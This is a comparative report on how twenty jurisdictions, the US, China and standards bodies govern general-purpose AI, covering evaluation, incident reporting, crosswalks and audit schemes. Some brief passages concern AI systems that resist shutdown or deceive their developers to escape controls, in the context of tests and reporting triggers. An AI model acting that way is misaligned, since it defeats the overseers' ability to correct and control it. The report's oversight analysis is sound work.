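Schwab and colleagues wanted to code jurisdictions that have to govern GPAI models built elsewhere, so they excluded any that is home to a developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This ruled out the US and China. France and Canada were borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere train GPAI models there, but outside estimates put those models below the threshold. The twenty jurisdictions they chose are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, the EU, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland,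 Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the UK. They chose them partly for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read, so the percentages describe only these twenty.

The next step was a scope test to decide whether an instrument concerned GPAI. An instrument could pass by defining GPAI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI, or by containing provisions that respond to risks specific to GPAI. Loss of control over a system and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks. Instruments other than national strategies also had to direct an identified actor to do something. Court rulings and companies' voluntary pledges were outside the scope.

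The scope test affects the results a good deal. It excluded the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject, because the convention addresses AI in general. South Africa ended up with no instruments because its only candidate was a draft policy that the government withdrew in April 2026.

The researchers then read each instrument in full and usually made one record per section. They kept only provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities (including monitoring for breaches), and reporting serious incidents.

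The coding separates provisions on the same subject by who must act and whether they are legally binding. The EU and Singapore both address the testing of frontier models, but only the EU provision obliges companies to do it. Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. This is coded as a mandatory duty on the provider, set out in binding law. In its 2023 national AI strategy, Singapore's government commits to testing frontier models itself. This is coded as a duty on a public authority, set out in a strategy with no legal force.

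Schwab and colleagues recorded an instrument's legal form separately from the wording of each provision, because non-binding guidelines can use "must" and statutes can use "should". They coded a "should" provision as enforceable soft law if the body that issued it has enforcement powers, and as a non-enforceable recommendation otherwise. For example, a central bank that writes "should" to the banks it licenses can raise the matter at its next inspection, which a ministry writing to the general public cannot do. The dataset has 55 enforceable soft law provisions and 126 non-enforceable recommendations.

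Of the 587 records, 382 are provisions and 205 are confirmed absences. Twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, or 92 with the three subnational units also mapped, so the 205 absences cannot each be a separate gap in a country's rules. Many are presumably absences from single instruments.

To check its work, the team interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan, and sent experts on the other seventeen jurisdictions a written report to verify. The AI model Claude proposed the coding for 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher compared each proposal with the source text before accepting it.

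### Counting laws instead of coding them

Trackers, such as the OECD's list of each state's AI instruments, take less work to build. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the AI-related laws that G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025. The US passed the most, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17, while China passed one.

This ranking is a very poor measure of regulation. The American total includes the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent, but by mid-2026 it included no general law on frontier developers. The count of legislation leaves out several binding sets of rules for AI services in China, probably because government departments made most of them. Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws does not measure their significance, and that a large law with many AI provisions counts only once.

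The same report finds that US states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025. It counts any law whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so the total includes laws with opposite purposes. For example, California's SB 53 places duties on developers, while Montana's Right to Compute Act limits what the state government may restrict.

Another method is to read the documents closely without a coding scheme. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) examines more than 40 documents from the EU, US states, China, Japan and South Korea to help companies comply. It lists the documents and describes a detailed content analysis, but gives no rules for deciding what counts as a requirement. A compliance officer may still find the overview useful, but another researcher could not repeat the analysis and expect to get the same result.

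### What the twenty jurisdictions require

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions (85 of 382) are in binding law. The EU, with 26, and Brazil, with 18, account for more than half of these binding provisions. Ten jurisdictions, including Japan, Israel and Switzerland, have no binding provisions of their own. The ten also include France and Germany, because the researchers counted EU law separately from national law.

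The gap between how many provisions exist and how many are binding is clearest for evaluation. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen jurisdictions, of which six are binding. Two of the six apply to the company that built the model: Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act. The paper is not quite consistent about the Korean article, since its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer.

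Of the 136 provisions, 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some offer a choice and appear in both groups. Third-party assessment often comes from an older field of regulation. The Dubai International Financial Centre, for instance, has a detailed certification scheme for AI systems because its data protection commissioner already had the power to accredit certifiers.

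The instruments name sixteen methods, from safety testing to audit, but most provisions do not specify a threshold, a benchmark or conditions for failure. A developer could therefore comply with most of them by running almost any test and keeping a record of it. Safety testing is the most common method, appearing in 21 provisions. Four provisions call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system, and only two call for tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

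Of the rules on assessing systemic risk, 46 per cent give the task to a public authority rather than a company. Fewer than a quarter require the assessor to share the result with a named authority, so a company may find a serious risk and have no duty to tell anyone.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. A regulator can have a capability tested before release, but can usually act on a forbidden use only once somebody has tried it. None of the prohibitions sets a capability level at which the ban begins, and 56 per cent include no method for detecting a breach.

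In the sample, only the EU and South Korea tie duties to a property of the model. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Passing the EU's threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can try to rebut. In South Korea, the duties apply only if a model passes the compute threshold, is state of the art and meets a test of severity.

### Four ways to arrange evaluation

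Schwab and colleagues sort the jurisdictions into four families according to how they arrange evaluation.

The EU is the main example of a jurisdiction that places a binding duty on providers. Its AI Act requires the test and provides for fines, but does not require an outside tester. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would create similar duties, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form, because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

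In the UK, Japan and Canada, the state acts as evaluator by building the capacity to test, and companies take part by agreement. Japan also uses government purchasing to put pressure on companies. Its 2026 guideline for government use of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets. It also requires verification before a system goes into use and again after a major change of model. The guideline does not bind companies that do not sell to the Japanese government.

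Singapore and India publish methods but do not require anyone to use them. Singapore's guidance covers red-teaming, resistance to malicious prompts and the integrity of training data in more technical detail than most binding laws do.

In Australia and the UAE, the main national AI documents are advisory, and the evaluation duties with any force come from bodies that already had power over the organisation concerned. In Australia, these duties come mostly from government in its role as a buyer or user of AI. Thirteen of the country's 25 evaluation provisions come from the state of New South Wales, whose agencies must assess whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception. In the UAE, the central bank expects the financial firms it licenses to have outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year.

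These families are more informative than a score because they show what can happen after a test finds a problem. If a test in Brussels shows a dangerous fault, a regulator can order a remedy. In London, the institute can tell the company and publish the finding, while in Singapore the response is up to whoever ran the test. Some countries are hard to place, however. South Korea has a binding article on evaluation but doesn't clearly fit any family, and Japan could as easily belong with the countries that borrow authority.

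### The United States and China

The sample leaves out the two countries where most frontier developers are based, and so omits the laws that apply to them most directly. For the US, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* fills much of this gap by comparing nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments AI companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic.

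All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. They differ in which developers they cover. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's computing and revenue thresholds. According to Epoch AI figures cited by CSIS, three known models were above 10^26 operations in May 2026, and about fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, the EU's strictest tier covered about eighteen models and California's covered three.

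The nine documents also differ in legal status. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are law. When CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026, Illinois had recently approved its bill, SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The laws that passed are milder than their first drafts. New York's legislators removed a ban on releasing models that pose too high a risk, and both New York and California dropped mandatory outside evaluation, though Illinois kept it.

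| Law | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not required | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | Optional, but developers disclose whether they used it | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional, with the same disclosure | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

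*The table draws on CSIS, and on Schwab and colleagues for the EU deadline.*

CSIS treats the overlap as an emerging consensus, but notes that many of the same people and companies helped to shape the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Agreement among the nine documents is therefore weaker evidence that safety frameworks are the right tool than nine independent judgements would be.

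Federal pressure is mostly against state rules. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes an executive order of December 2025 that told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, two members of Congress from opposite parties published a draft bill that would adopt much of the states' approach and block state laws on AI development for three years. Several duties in a table of American requirements could therefore cease to apply at once.

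Federal duties can also come from laws that a search for AI rules would miss. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive to block people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This directive constrained a developer more than anything in SB 53 does.

China regulates AI mainly through departmental rules, added one subject at a time. Seven departments jointly issued the 2023 rules on generative AI services. Rules from September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and labels embedded in the file. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI into national legislation for the first time and calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. In April 2026, ten departments issued a trial guideline that requires organisations working on AI to set up ethics committees.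 Government departments arrange expert reviews of high-risk work, such as systems that can sway public opinion or make decisions on their own where safety is at stake.

As the University of Turku describes them, these triggers depend on what a service does and whom it might influence, not on an amount of computing. A comparison built around frontier thresholds would therefore capture little of China's regulation, although local regulators there have already acted against AI services that operated without the required filing.

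### When a developer has to report an incident

Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four elements: who receives the report, what event triggers it, when it is due, and the consequence of not reporting. They found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are in EU law, and the other is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own use of generative AI. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

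Even the European duty sets no fixed reporting deadline for GPAI models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" or face fines. The specific deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to health or property, come from the voluntary code of practice and do not bind developers that have not signed it.

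The EU amended these rules in 2026 through a package called the digital omnibus. Some providers now report directly to the AI Office instead of to national authorities. The package also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity. That power was one way the code's deadlines could have become binding on companies that hadn't signed it. The Commission had proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties on GPAI models kept their original dates and have applied since August 2025.

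A duty to report is useful only if the right events trigger it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed an eight-step procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They tested it on ten cases, of which five led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action. They used the difficulties from these tests to examine SB 53 and the AI Act, as both stood in April 2026.

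Gomez and colleagues argue that both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. If someone steals a model's weights, California's SB 53 counts the theft as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. The developer sees the theft but not what the thief does next, so it may never learn that it has something to report. SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developer to escape its controls is the only trigger they found in either law that clearly applies without confirmed harm. In public health, by contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.

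Under both laws, each incident is also judged separately. In one of the ten cases, users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, while all of them together rate four or five. EU financial regulation requires firms to group computer failures that share a cause, but neither AI law has a working equivalent.

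California's thresholds for catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) are easy to apply but leave out many harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. The EU's wording covers more but is harder to apply, because developers have no agreed way to tell when harm to someone's health becomes "serious".

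These criticisms of the legal texts are well supported, because readers can check them against the wording. The ten-case test provides weaker support. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently, and their results illustrate how. Escalation on grounds of severity requires level four. Neither the Grok case nor a case about chatbots and mental health reached that level on the numerical scale in any single category of harm, yet the results list both as escalated. Schwab also co-wrote this paper, so the two studies' agreement about gaps in reporting is not independent confirmation.

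### What the categories and counts leave out

Every coding scheme depends on a judgment about what good rules contain. Schwab and colleagues based their definition of GPAI and their four areas on the AI Act, OECD documents and the G7's Hiroshima process. They acknowledge that the EU's near-complete coverage therefore reflects both the framework's origin and the content of EU law. They tried to limit this effect by setting a lower bar for systemic risk than the EU does and by accepting definitions that cover only generative AI.

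They also re-ran the main analysis without the twelve instruments included only through such a definition, and the pattern held. This usefully tests the scope rule but does not remove the European slant. To test the effect of that slant, someone would have to code the same countries with categories taken from elsewhere. A scheme based on Chinese rules would cover the filing of algorithms and the labelling of content, and might rank the countries quite differently.

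Counts of provisions can also mislead. Each section of a text normally makes one record, so a country that writes long guidance in many short sections gets a high number. The UK has 44 provisions and South Korea has 16. Twelve of the UK's provisions are binding, but they all come from two laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the provider of a GPAI model. South Korea's 16 include binding provisions that cover a definition, a threshold and assessment. Schwab and colleagues say their counts show where rules are dense rather than strong, a distinction that any ranking based on the dataset would lose.

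A rule's legal form can also be a misleading guide to how much force it has in practice. Japan has no binding law in the dataset, yet the Japanese expert the team interviewed said that companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of screening telecommunications suppliers on security grounds, which the ministry issued as guidance. The ministry did not name the supplier it had in mind, but everyone understood which one it meant.

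Guidance that is not legally binding can have practical force in other countries too. The UAE central bank's guidance on AI is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it puts its licence at risk. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that businesses disclose when customers are talking to an AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves. In Canada, by contrast, an expert said that the voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

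Guidance is sometimes binding, but the text alone is not enough to tell when. This seems to depend on whether the issuing body has some other power over the company, such as through a licence or a contract. Schwab and colleagues' category of enforceable soft law covers some of these cases. It would not cover the Japanese case if the ministry has no formal enforcement power, and the evidence for that case is one interview.

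### Whether two coders would agree

Careful readers will sometimes disagree about whether a sentence in a guideline imposes a duty. The usual check is to have two people code the same provisions separately and compare their answers. For example, they might each read 100 provisions and answer yes or no to the question "Does this require a test before release?"

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
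| Coder A: yes | 20 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, which sounds good. But each says yes to 30 per cent of the provisions, so they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. Both would say yes 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time and no 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time, which makes 58 per cent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

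κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The coders' kappa was 0.52, only about halfway between the agreement expected by chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). Of the 40 provisions that at least one coder marked yes, the coders agreed on 20.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories, which are often the interesting ones. If two coders look for binding rules among 136 evaluation provisions and each finds six, but only three are the same, they agree on 130 of the 136, or 96 per cent, while kappa is about 0.48. A finding such as "six are binding" would then depend heavily on who did the coding.

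Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues, and CSIS do not report kappa or any other figure for agreement between coders. Schwab and colleagues did have experts review every jurisdiction, and they required a second researcher for any record that was coded with AI help and flagged as low-confidence. An expert who reads a finished report is more likely to notice a missing law than to notice that one researcher coded "should ensure" as a recommendation while another coded it as a requirement.

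This matters more than usual here because the team assigned each jurisdiction to one researcher. If one researcher coded more strictly than the others, that strictness will look like a difference between countries. In at least one case, the paper's classifications conflict. The findings count the Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts as binding law and as the source of one of the six binding evaluation provisions, but the reference list labels it soft law.

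A second researcher could code a random tenth of each jurisdiction's provisions without seeing the first set of codes or Claude's suggestions. Seeing the same suggestions would make the two researchers agree more often. Outsiders cannot easily do this check yet, because Schwab and colleagues have published their lists of instruments, institutions and definitions but share the records of individual provisions only on request.

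## Mapping technical standards and assurance schemes onto each other

Laws on general-purpose AI rarely specify how to test a model. That detail comes mostly from technical standards, codes and voluntary frameworks, and enough of these now exist that developers ask how far their work under one counts towards another. Governments face a similar question when they consider accepting a foreign assessment. The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one document to those of another, clause by clause.

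### Reading a crosswalk

To make a crosswalk, an analyst looks in document B for a counterpart to each clause of document A and marks the match as full, partial or missing. The result can depend on which document the analyst starts from. Suppose A requires a developer to test its model for hacking ability before release, and B requires the same test by people who did not build the model. A company that meets B also meets A, but one that meets A may not meet B. The percentage covered can also depend on the starting document. If a code has 10 requirements, a standard has 40, and they have 9 in common, the standard covers 90 per cent of the code, but the code covers 22.5 per cent of the standard.

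NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024) offers a more exact notation, designed for cybersecurity and privacy documents. An item in one document can be equal to an item in another, a subset of it, a superset of it, partly overlapping ("intersects with") or unrelated. The mapper also states whether they compared wording, meaning or practical effect, because the relationship can depend on which was compared. For example, two NIST items on digital identities are nearly identical, except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". They only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

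Most official AI crosswalks record only that two items are related. They are quick to produce, but readers have to open both documents to find out what the relationship is. The Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue of security controls, gives more detail in its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025), which labels each pair with the type of relationship and has a column for its strength.

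Two standards can cover the same topic but differ in how much a company has to show (stringency) and who checks it (independence). Independence can be easy to misread, for example, in the crosswalk NIST hosts between its AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The framework's Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. The crosswalk pairs it with several ISO clauses, including the one on a company's internal audit programme. The pairing is fair, since a company can satisfy Measure 1.3 with its own staff, but a reader who sees "independent assessors" matched to an ISO clause could easily conclude that ISO requires an outside check.

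### The main documents

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation does this. Among its companion standards, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management, ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessments, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that issue 42001 certificates.

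NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance organised around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its Generative AI Profile, added in 2024, suggests specific actions under each. Kim and colleagues class both the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as tools meant mainly for internal use.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with GPAI models directly. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of GPAI models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk.

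China's standards committee TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. It divides risks into those arising from the technology itself and those arising from its use, and proposes countermeasures for each. The framework is not binding and contains few measurable requirements. Related standards contain more of them, above all GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and was developed from a 2024 TC260 technical document.

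Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework with a software toolkit. It combines technical tests with questions about a company's processes. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that owns it, says it covers 11 principles, including safety, fairness and accountability.

### What the official crosswalks found

Singapore and the US have worked longest on mapping their frameworks onto each other. When they published their first crosswalk in October 2023, Singapore's IMDA announced that AI Verify and the NIST framework "are aligned". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other.

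The table supports a weaker claim, that the two documents address many of the same topics. The NIST (2023) version matches one broad item, on having risk policies in place, to AI Verify items under nine different headings. Matching this broadly would make almost any two documents on responsible AI look aligned.

IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is much more detailed. It goes through the suggested actions in the Generative AI Profile one at a time and gives at least one AI Verify item for each action it lists. However, it matches 19 actions to the same item, 9.10.1 under accountability. These include all three actions listed under Measure 1.3, which covers who carries out assessments. Either the Singaporean item is very broad or some of the matches are loose, and the table has no column that would let readers tell which.

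AI Verify also has a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) finds counterparts for all nine groups of controls in the ISO standard's Annex A. It does not map the main body of the standard, which contains the clause on internal audit, so readers cannot use it to compare who does the checking.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists these tables alongside others, including mappings to Japanese and Korean guidelines. Outside organisations supplied many of the tables, and Microsoft made the one for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST warns that listing a table does not imply that either of the mapped documents comprehensively covers the other. Coverage is weakest for the two jurisdictions with the most binding rules, China and the EU. The list includes no Chinese document, and its only entry on the EU's AI Act dates from January 2023 and uses the proposed text, from before legislators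 had agreed the chapter on GPAI models.

### Why following the EU code does not create a presumption of conformity

Two documents with the same wording can differ in legal effect. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a company that follows a harmonised standard receives a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat it as complying with the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. If the company follows the Code of Practice instead, it can use this as evidence of compliance but still has to satisfy the Commission. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) confirms that the code carries no presumption.

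The difference comes from how the two kinds of document are made. For a harmonised standard, the Commission formally asks the European standards organisations for a text, which they draft by consensus. The presumption begins only when the Commission has accepted the text and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The code did not go through this procedure. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes it as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the standards.

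Signing the code still has advantages. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that choose another route. No provider can claim the presumption of conformity until a harmonised standard for GPAI models exists, so in practice providers must either sign the code or show the Commission that their own method is adequate.

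### Independent assessment before release in four regimes

Regimes that cover the same topic can still differ greatly, as with the requirement that someone independent assess a model before its release. All four regimes below address pre-release testing in some way.

| Regime | What to test | Who tests | Threshold | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons | The developer and, with exceptions, independent outside evaluators | Risk levels that the developer defines | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
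| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risks the organisation has identified | Internal experts, independent assessors, or both | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Whoever the organisation chooses |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Mainly unlawful, discriminatory or otherwise harmful output | The provider or an outside body | Fixed pass rates | The regulator, when the provider files the service |
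| Singapore's AI Verify | Performance and processes under 11 principles | The company or a tester it chooses | No overall pass mark | Whoever the company chooses |

The EU code comes closest to requiring independent evaluation, but it excuses a developer from using outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be at least as safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce.

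China has the most exact thresholds. In one check, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. In another, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. The provider may do all of this testing itself. Both thresholds are easy to verify, but the first permits up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. A service that gives acceptable answers 89 per cent of the time would also pass a 1,000-question test about one time in six by chance.

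The Chinese standard is stricter about thresholds, and the EU code is stricter about who tests. They also mostly test for different dangers, and the Chinese standard covers services offered to the public while the EU code covers models, so ranking either as stricter overall would be a mistake. Illinois's SB 315 will go further than all four on independence by requiring annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, though these audits are not tied to a release.

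ISO/IEC 42001 is missing from the table because it does not set a test for a model. A certified company has a process for deciding what to test, so two certified companies can decide to test different things.

### AI Assurance Levels

A common scale would make it easier to compare regimes that differ in several respects at once. The most developed proposal is the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) from Brundage and colleagues, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. An audit at a high AAL could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

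An AAL-1 assessment might test the claim that a model will not help with a serious cyberattack. A single team typically spends a few weeks querying several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off. It sees some internal documents but largely accepts what the company tells it. The team can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. It will probably miss abilities that take unusual skill to draw out, and it cannot detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 and say that some recent assessments already reach this level.

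An AAL-2 audit takes months and costs about $1 million or more. The auditors repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it reported them accurately, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but it may miss problems in areas the auditors did not sample, including a second model the company never mentioned.

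At AAL-3, lead auditors stay for years, have full access to all models, and may examine any part of the company. They track its use of computing power closely enough to notice an undisclosed major training run. The company no longer pays them directly. Someone who believed the company would cheat whenever it could would still not rely on the result when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4 is meant for that sceptic, and has several teams with no shared dependencies inspect the company's buildings at short notice, test samples of its hardware for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control and suggest that such audits could verify an agreement between the US and China. They put the cost of AAL-3 and AAL-4 at several million dollars a year.

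In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The AAL scale would add a useful column to a crosswalk. An outside evaluation under the EU code that lasted three weeks and relied on ordinary queries would reach AAL-1 at best, and a self-assessment under the Chinese standard would not qualify for any level. The scale's weakness is that each level combines duration, access, methods and independence, which do not always rise together. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their laboratories with privileges similar to those of employees. These evaluators could have access well beyond AAL-1, but the companies would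 still choose them. A comparison should therefore report the components as well as the level, because a single number would not show this difference.

### Independent verification organisations

Assurance levels describe an audit but don't determine who may carry one out. US legislators have taken up the idea of an independent verification organisation (IVO), an expert body licensed to check whether AI systems meet set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws and proposes rules for IVOs.

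California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply to the state for status as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require developers to use one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five IVOs, and companies that pass an IVO's assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The Illinois law requires audits but names no authority to approve the auditors, who need only be competent and financially independent of the developers.

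Kalkar and colleagues are mainly concerned with how evaluators are paid. They compare the current market, in which developers choose and pay their evaluators, to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Under their proposal, companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would select and pay the independent verification organization (IVO). IVOs could not sell advice on fixing problems to the companies they assess.

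Their rules on access address a related weakness. The IVO would record its questions, methods and evidence needs before testing. A separate oversight body would judge whether the IVO's requests were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes with the company. If the company still withheld something important, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The company would then not get a clean result, so it would benefit less from withholding information.

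The company and the oversight body would receive the full assessment report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. A business using the model would see the findings relevant to its own system. Standards bodies would get anonymous data from many assessments, and the public would get a statement of the scope, overall result and limitations.

These proposals draw on existing institutions, such as the US board that oversees accounting firms and the fees that drug companies pay for official reviews. They would also require several new bodies, and nobody has yet tried the combination on AI. The people who wrote the paper work for organisations in the evaluation field, as do some of those who wrote the assurance levels, so both groups have an interest in a larger market for audits. The two groups differ on scope. Kalkar and colleagues object that most of the American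 laws and bills concentrate on catastrophic risk in frontier models, and they want IVOs to also examine ordinary uses, such as screening job applicants.

### Accepting another country's assessment

For many products, a company can have a test done in one country and use the result in another. A phone charger, for example, is tested by a published method in a laboratory whose competence the national accreditation body has checked, usually against ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation bodies in different countries inspect one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Governments can then sign a mutual recognition agreement that commits their regulators to accept the results. German authorities do not need to assess a Korean laboratory themselves, because they trust the body that checked it.

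Article 39 of the EU's AI Act similarly allows assessment bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of European ones. But this applies only to high-risk AI systems, not to GPAI models. A foreign auditor's certificate could still be used as evidence in a discussion with the AI Office, but the Office would not have to accept it.

GPAI also lacks most of what such agreements depend on. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still found neither criteria nor institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. Test results are also less consistent. The result of a test of a model's hacking ability depends on the tester's skill, the software around the model, and the time allowed, whereas a charger test gives much the same result in any competent laboratory. Accreditation bodies would normally measure this variation with proficiency tests, in which many laboratories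 examine the same item.

Some standards for AI assurance have started to appear. Brundage and colleagues mention AEF-1, a first set of standards for frontier evaluations, which includes rules on access and conflicts of interest. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to check certifiers of management systems. As a result, the AI certificates that other countries could most easily accept today are those about a company's procedures.

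A deeper difficulty is that the systems being assessed keep changing. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions that the IVO examined, and should not transfer automatically to another jurisdiction. Restricting transfer between jurisdictions makes sense for a hiring tool, because the law and the applicants differ between countries. It is less convincing for tests of whether a model can design a working cyberattack, because the result hardly depends on where the user lives. Countries could therefore begin by recognising each other's tests of dangerous capabilities, for a named model version and a limited period.

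### Procedures and behaviour

The most common criticism of standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 is that they certify procedures and barely cover how a model behaves. A company could hold regular risk meetings and keep perfect records, yet still release a model that writes code for cyberattacks. White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that the OECD economist Luis Aranda told a 2026 standards summit that standards "tell you what good looks like" but not how to measure it.

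Procedures still matter, even though the criticism is correct about what a certificate proves. A behavioural test covers one version of a model, whereas a working procedure should also catch problems in the next one. Some failures, such as a manager overriding a safety decision, can't be detected from a model's answers. Kim and colleagues therefore combine evidence about procedures with model tests in their assurance method. They acknowledge relying on the widely accepted premise that good processes lead to better systems, which would take long studies across many fields to prove. Until someone does those studies, a regulator has little basis for accepting a management certificate in place of a model test.

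### Standards that go out of date

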